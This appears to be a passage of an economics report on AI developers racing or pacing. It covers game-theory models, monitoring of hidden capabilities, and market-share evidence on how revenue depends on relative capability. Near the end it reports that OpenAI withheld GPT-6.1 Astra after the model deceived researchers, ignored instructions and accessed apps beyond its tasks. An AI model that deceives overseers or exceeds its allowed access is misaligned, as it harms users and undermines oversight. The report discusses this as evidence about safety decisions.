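Laboratory evidence partly supports the theory. In *Indefinitely repeated contests* (2021), an experiment by Brookins, Ryvkin and Smyth, people spent less when the expected horizon was longer, though this effect weakened with experience. They also spent less when the end was uncertain than when they knew the number of contests in advance. In the longer treatments, people cooperated less when they shared the prize than when one player won all of it, although theory predicts no difference. Sharing the market may therefore reduce spending between strangers, as some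 of the one-shot experiments found, without helping long-term rivals restrain each other.

### Slowing down together

Some AI executives have said they would like to slow down if their rivals did. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who answered "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier" so safety research could catch up, and other American AI leaders soon voiced support.

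In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would cooperate on safety without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses how fast to advance, from a full stop (0) to full speed (1). A safety threshold, the level of capability that society can handle without risk, rises at a fixed speed g. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever. This risk remains even if the firms pause, until the threshold catches up. Racing means always advancing at full speed, and pacing means advancing together along the threshold.

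One more unit of capability raises a firm's own profit at the rate α and lowers its rival's at the rate β. If the hazard rate above the threshold is a constant λ, the outcomes are:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot sustain pacing.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower limit comes from comparing what the firms earn together if both race with what they earn if both pace. Racing makes both firms' profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), while pacing avoids the hazard λ. The upper limit comes from the choice facing a single firm whose rival never slows down. If that firm paces for a while, it gives up (1 − g)α in growth but avoids the hazard, so above this limit it prefers to slow down even alone.

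Suppose α = 0.5, β = 0.45, the discount rate is 10 percent a year, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. The limits are 2.5 and 25 percent a year. At a hazard of 10 percent a year, pacing is worth 13.3 years of current profit to each firm, and racing only 6.7. Each firm would much prefer that both pace, but if it expects the other to race, slowing down brings only temporary safety and leaves it behind its rival.

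Self-interest does not stop these firms from racing when the danger is moderate. They would race at a 2 percent annual risk of disaster, although that risk reaches about 50 percent over 35 years. Faster safety progress helps because the firms give up less when they pace. At g = 0.8, the two limits fall to 1 and 10 percent.

If the market's growth, α − β, stays the same, its decisiveness, which equals α + β here, affects only the upper limit. Doubling customers' sensitivity to a lead leaves the lower limit at 2.5 percent but raises the upper one from 25 to 49 percent. Pacing therefore remains possible in a more decisive market, but racing can persist at much higher levels of danger.

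Firms that start far above the threshold may prefer to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and leave them exposed to danger in the meantime.

### Hidden capabilities

Pacing is harder to sustain when a firm can advance in secret. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that rivals see a new model only when its developer deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races can then build up a lead before its rival responds. It keeps that lead even if the rival races forever afterwards. For the example above, their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing survives:

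| Hazard per year | Longest lag | Longest lag if customers are twice as sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.5 months | 1.7 months |
| 5% | 16 months | 8 months |
| 10% | 46 months | 20 months |

Decisiveness therefore matters more when capabilities are hidden. A steeper market makes a secret lead more valuable, so rivals have to discover it sooner. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, such as staff from the nonprofit METR, could effectively shorten the lag by reporting on internal models before deployment. The reports would help only if rivals believed them, and they would be unnecessary if each developer preferred to slow down alone, which happens in this model once the hazard is above the upper limit.

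When firms distrust each other, better monitoring can also keep them from stopping. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, and each firm suspects that its rival may be determined never to stop. In one very dangerous example, with a hazard rate of 1 per year, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. If news of a stop takes three years on average to arrive, two willing firms can still agree to stop together, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. If the news takes one year, each prefers to keep going until it confirms that the other has stopped, so neither ever stops. If the news takes six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival would soon find out and follow.

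A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undo an agreement to stop at the same time. The danger comes from waiting for confirmation, so developers could avoid it if an outside body verified that all of them were ready before any of them stopped. Developers that can restart after a pause can also threaten to resume if a rival does. Fudenberg and Koh expect that such threats could support an early halt, but warn that they could also keep a race going.

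## How steeply AI revenue rises with relative capability

Decisiveness, r, has mostly ranged from 1 to 20 in the examples so far. A developer that holds back a model for safety loses little at r = 1 and a great deal at r = 20, so the value of r in the real AI market matters. Since 2025, economists have published several studies of the demand for AI models. The main ones don't report r, but their results allow rough estimates. Total usage seems to respond fairly gently to a lead in capability. New customers, profits and share prices probably respond more steeply.

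### Working out r from market shares

The demand model in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) suggests a way to estimate r. Each customer values supplier i at

θ ln Kᵢ − pᵢ + a random personal taste

where K is capability and p is price. Market shares are then proportional to Kᵢ^θ · exp(−pᵢ). This is the ratio form with an adjustment for price, and θ is r. For two suppliers that charge the same price,

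r = ln(s₁/s₂) / ln(K₁/K₂)

If one supplier is 10 percent more capable and has 60 percent of their combined sales, r is about 4.3.

But capability is rarely the only difference between two suppliers. Suppose the leader would have a 55 percent share even with an equally good model, because phones come with its assistant installed. Capability then accounts for only the increase from 55 to 60 percent, and r falls to 2.1. Google has this kind of advantage. At the end of May 2026, Gemini had 27.7 percent of the AI assistant market, against 46.4 percent for ChatGPT and 10.3 percent for Claude. The newsletter Briefs attributes much of Gemini's rise to Google building it into Search, Workspace and Android.

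A chip shortage can also hide customers' preferences. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 and then had to pause new subscriptions because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted one. Losing customers may also lead a company to rush out a better model or cut its prices, so a good release can coincide with a falling share.

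Even with perfect sales data, the estimate of r would depend on how we measure capability. Suppose one model gets 95 percent of a test right and another 90 percent, and the better one has 60 percent of their combined sales. If capability is the share of correct answers, the leader is 5.6 percent ahead and r is 7.5, but if it is the inverse of the error rate, the leader is twice as capable and r is 0.6. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that a rise in a benchmark index from 20 to 21 may be worth more or less than a rise from 60 to 61.

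For decisions about safety, it is more useful to ask how much market share a developer loses by being a month behind, because that number doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability.

### What blind votes imply

The cleanest evidence on quality comes from LMArena, a website where users submit a request and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, so brand, price and distribution can't affect the votes. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) fitted a logit model to about 85,000 of these comparisons from 2024 and 2025. Ten more points on a 100-point benchmark index raised the value of a model's answers by 0.31 to 0.36 on the logit scale. With otherwise identical answers, a model with a ten-point lead would win about 58 percent of the votes that picked a winner.

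This slope corresponds to an r of about 2 near a score of 60 and about 1 near a score of 30, because one point is a larger percentage of a lower score.

The same slope gives a rough estimate of the revenue a developer loses by being a month behind. On a similar index that Demirer and colleagues use, the top score rose from 8 in late 2022 to just over 70 in December 2025, or about 1.7 points a month. If that pace applied to the voters' index, a developer one month behind two equal rivals would lose about 1.3 percentage points of market share. In a market worth $30 billion a year, that comes to $33 million for each month it stays behind. Gan's model assumes a similar loss of 1.7 percentage points. If progress were faster, the loss from being a month behind would grow in proportion.

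But a single vote is a noisy test, and a company choosing a supplier can run many. If it tries both models on 100 typical requests and buys the one that wins more often, the model with the ten-point lead gets the contract about 94 percent of the time. For nearly equal models, this procedure is eight times as sensitive to quality as a single vote, so an r of 2 becomes an r of about 16. Careful buyers could make revenue rise very steeply with relative capability, even though most people can barely tell the models apart in one conversation.

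Differences in what buyers want prevent this. Caoui finds that users broadly agree on the value of a more capable model but disagree a lot about length, formatting and tone. Their tasks also differ. A higher coding score goes with higher ratings for coding and mathematics, but lower ratings for at least half the writing requests. Two careful companies could therefore run the same test and pick different suppliers.

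Revenue probably rises more steeply with relative capability within a single use than in the market as a whole. Demirer and colleagues measured concentration on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. In many categories, including programming and health, usage was as concentrated as in a market with only two or three equal firms. In translation it was almost as concentrated as in a market that two firms split 89 to 11. Overall concentration was much lower because different model developers led in different categories. However, concentration need not come from capability, since translation users mostly chose cheap models with modest scores.

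### Shares after major releases

Market shares on OpenRouter shifted a lot during 2025. Anthropic had about half of all usage early in the year, after it released Claude 3.5 and 3.7. Google reached just above 40 percent by the middle of the year with Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and xAI took the lead after releasing Grok Code Fast 1 in late August. None of the ten most used models in December existed in February.

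Customers rarely left one company for another when a new model appeared, even though these swings might suggest a very decisive market. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as usage of the new model rose, and usage of rivals' models hardly changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok Code Fast 1 grew quickly with no visible drop in usage of other popular models. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs*, an earlier version of this work, that usage of a new model jumped and then settled within a few weeks.

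The comparisons cover about 20 days on either side of each release, so they would miss customers who left slowly. They also can't show which supplier a new customer would otherwise have chosen. Grok Code Fast 1 was free in a popular coding app, so its success is poor evidence about capability.

In a growing market, shares can shift a lot even if few customers switch providers. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 24 percent in 2024 to 40 percent in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2025. Yet only 11 percent of teams had changed provider in the past year, and 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. These figures appear to come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. If the market had doubled and nobody had switched, Anthropic could have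 gone from 24 to 40 percent by winning 56 percent of the new spending. A lab's share of new spending can therefore rise much more steeply with relative capability than its share of total spending does.

One of Fradkin's examples shows how wrong a simple estimate of r can be. In spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9 percent on a coding benchmark and cost $1.25 per million tokens (the word fragments companies bill by). Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.4 percent without its extended reasoning and cost $3. Claude was still used more, so the formula would give a negative r. Part of the reason is that Google had limited how much people could use the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Programmers may also have liked something about Claude that the benchmark didn't measure, or had tools that worked better with it.

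Most usage doesn't go to the most capable models. In December 2025 the best model on OpenRouter scored above 70 on the index, but about 90 percent of usage went to models that scored 60 or less. A developer that lost the top position could still compete for nearly all of that usage.

### How readily customers move

If customers moved to whichever supplier was slightly better, they should also move to whichever was slightly cheaper. Open models allow an unusually good test of this, because many companies host the same model at different prices. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that charges 1 percent less gets only about 1.1 percent more usage. If hosts are treated as competing on cheapness, that is close to a ratio-form contest with r = 1, even though the product is identical. The hosts do differ in speed and reliability, and OpenRouter's automatic routing makes some of the choices,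 so the estimate reflects more than customers' habits.

Other evidence also suggests that price differences have a limited effect. Open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with similar scores but had only a quarter of OpenRouter usage in December 2025. On Microsoft's Azure service, about half of business customers used a single model in a given month, and most of the rest put more than 90 percent of their usage into one. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* suggests that customers may not switch because testing a replacement is expensive or because they have built their software around a particular model.

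*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) studied 27 weeks of usage up to February 2026 and found that customers were about 15 times as responsive to price changes among AI models of the same kind, open or closed, as to price changes across the two kinds. In the paper's statistical model, any advantage counts about four and a half times as much against a rival of the same kind as it would if all AI models were equally close substitutes. A closed developer that falls behind should therefore worry mainly about other closed developers. Lisk doesn't report how much quality affects demand. Even the price results are fragile, because companies almost never change the price of an existing AI model, and the statistical model breaks down under some assumptions about total market size.

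Customers may become less loyal. The industry study *State of AI* (2026) finds that price alone explains little about usage, but expects customers to become more price-sensitive as models converge in quality. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) also sees early signs of real competition between model developers, with improving performance and falling prices. As rivals' models become more alike, a small lead could decide more purchases.

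### Revenue, profit and company value

Better models usually cost more, so usage doesn't measure revenue directly. In the data from Demirer and colleagues, each extra point on the index is associated with a price about 4 percent higher. But revenue may not rise much more steeply than usage. If a 1 percent higher price loses a company about 1 percent of its sales, a leader earns roughly the same revenue whether it charges more or sells more.

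It is also unclear whether customers will keep paying as much for further improvements. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) generally assumes that each improvement adds less to the price buyers will accept than the one before. Current prices don't show this pattern, since they rise by a constant 4 percent per point, and each point therefore adds more dollars than the last. But prices also reflect the cost of running large models, so they are weak evidence of what buyers would pay.

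Profit rises more steeply than revenue with relative capability because many costs don't fall when customers leave. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion in revenue, a third of a $30 billion market, and spends $8 billion on research staff, chips and other fixed costs, leaving $2 billion in profit. At r = 2, giving up one percent of its capability reduces its revenue by 1.3 percent but its profit by 6.7 percent. A company with thin margins may therefore see a small delay as a serious threat even in a market where revenue rises only gradually with capability.

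Current revenue probably also understates what market share is worth to developers. The Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* interprets today's pricing as a sign that companies put adoption and growth ahead of short-term profit. Lisk's estimates imply that a 1 percent price increase would reduce sales by only about 0.8 percent, so companies could earn more now by charging more. Lisk suggests they may be keeping prices low to attract users who will find it hard to leave later.

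Company valuations can rise even more steeply with relative capability than revenue does, because investors are pricing many years of future profit. Between July 15 and 17, 2026, around the release of Kimi K3, the listed Chinese AI companies Zhipu and MiniMax lost 35.1 and 17.1 percent of their value. Until then, Zhipu had the highest-scoring open model. Taboga reports much smaller falls for Alibaba (0.7 percent) and Tencent (1.3 percent), which develop AI models but also have other large businesses. Futures linked to OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5.0 and 1.8 percent.

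Calculating r from these numbers would be a mistake, because the same days also brought company earnings reports, a fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, and the futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges that may not be very liquid. Still, the pattern makes sense if a company that sells little besides models has much more to lose from a strong rival.

Valuations might also include hopes of a decisive advantage, though it is disputed whether such an advantage exists. Bond investors gave little sign of expecting anything so dramatic. As of September 2025, MIT FutureTech described research which found that long-term interest rates fell after major model releases. Standard theory predicts that rates would rise if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon.

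### What developers' behavior reveals

Executives know more about their own customers than outside economists do, so their decisions may reveal how steeply they think revenue rises with relative capability. According to Taboga, American companies responded to the release of Kimi K3 by quickly releasing a series of products. This looks like competitive pressure, although some of those products must already have been close to completion.

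OpenAI then did the opposite and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported on September 29 that the company had confirmed it made the decision for safety reasons. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarized a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

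A developer that believed a month's delay would ruin it would be unlikely to do this. The estimate from blind votes puts the cost of being a month behind two equal rivals at $33 million, and that would rise to only about $260 million even if revenue rose eight times as steeply with relative capability. Avoiding one serious accident could easily be worth more. OpenAI also had new products to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before.

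Commercial motives alone may explain the decision. A model that accesses apps without permission would harm paying customers, and OpenAI could face lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Political pressure may have contributed, since the company signed the White House Accord the day after it confirmed the decision. Its leaders may also have sincerely believed the model was too dangerous. The decision would be stronger evidence of conviction if the model had endangered only outsiders, in ways customers could not have noticed.

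In November 2026 OpenAI said that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. If so, the company was losing some market share, but how much depends on whether its rivals slowed down too. The statement could also reassure business customers and regulators. Comparing release dates for OpenAI and its rivals before and after the change would be more informative than the statement alone.

Safety frameworks, in which developers set out their precautions in advance, sometimes mention rivals. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October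 2024 had a similar provision.

The clauses fit the theory that a developer's best level of safety depends on what its rivals do, but market share may not be the main reason for them. In the toy model with three firms and r = 5, if one firm abandoned safety, the other two would reduce theirs only from 0.23 to 0.20. Anthropic's policy gave a different reason, that Anthropic would add little to the danger once a rival had created a serious risk. A company's lawyers might also want the flexibility, whatever the state of the market. The conditions in OpenAI's clause count somewhat against a purely commercial explanation, because losing customers to a rival would not be enough to trigger the clause.

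Anthropic's call in September 2026 for the industry to pace frontier AI development is even harder to interpret. A company in a steep market has a strong reason to support a joint slowdown, even if it would never slow down alone. It could also make such a call because it expects regulation and wants to influence it, has a reputation for safety to maintain, or is short of chips and would welcome a slower race. A company sincerely worried about catastrophe would say the same thing. Anthropic could make its motives clearer by accepting inspections that would be costly to its business, or by delaying a model, while its rivals carried on, over a risk its customers couldn't see.
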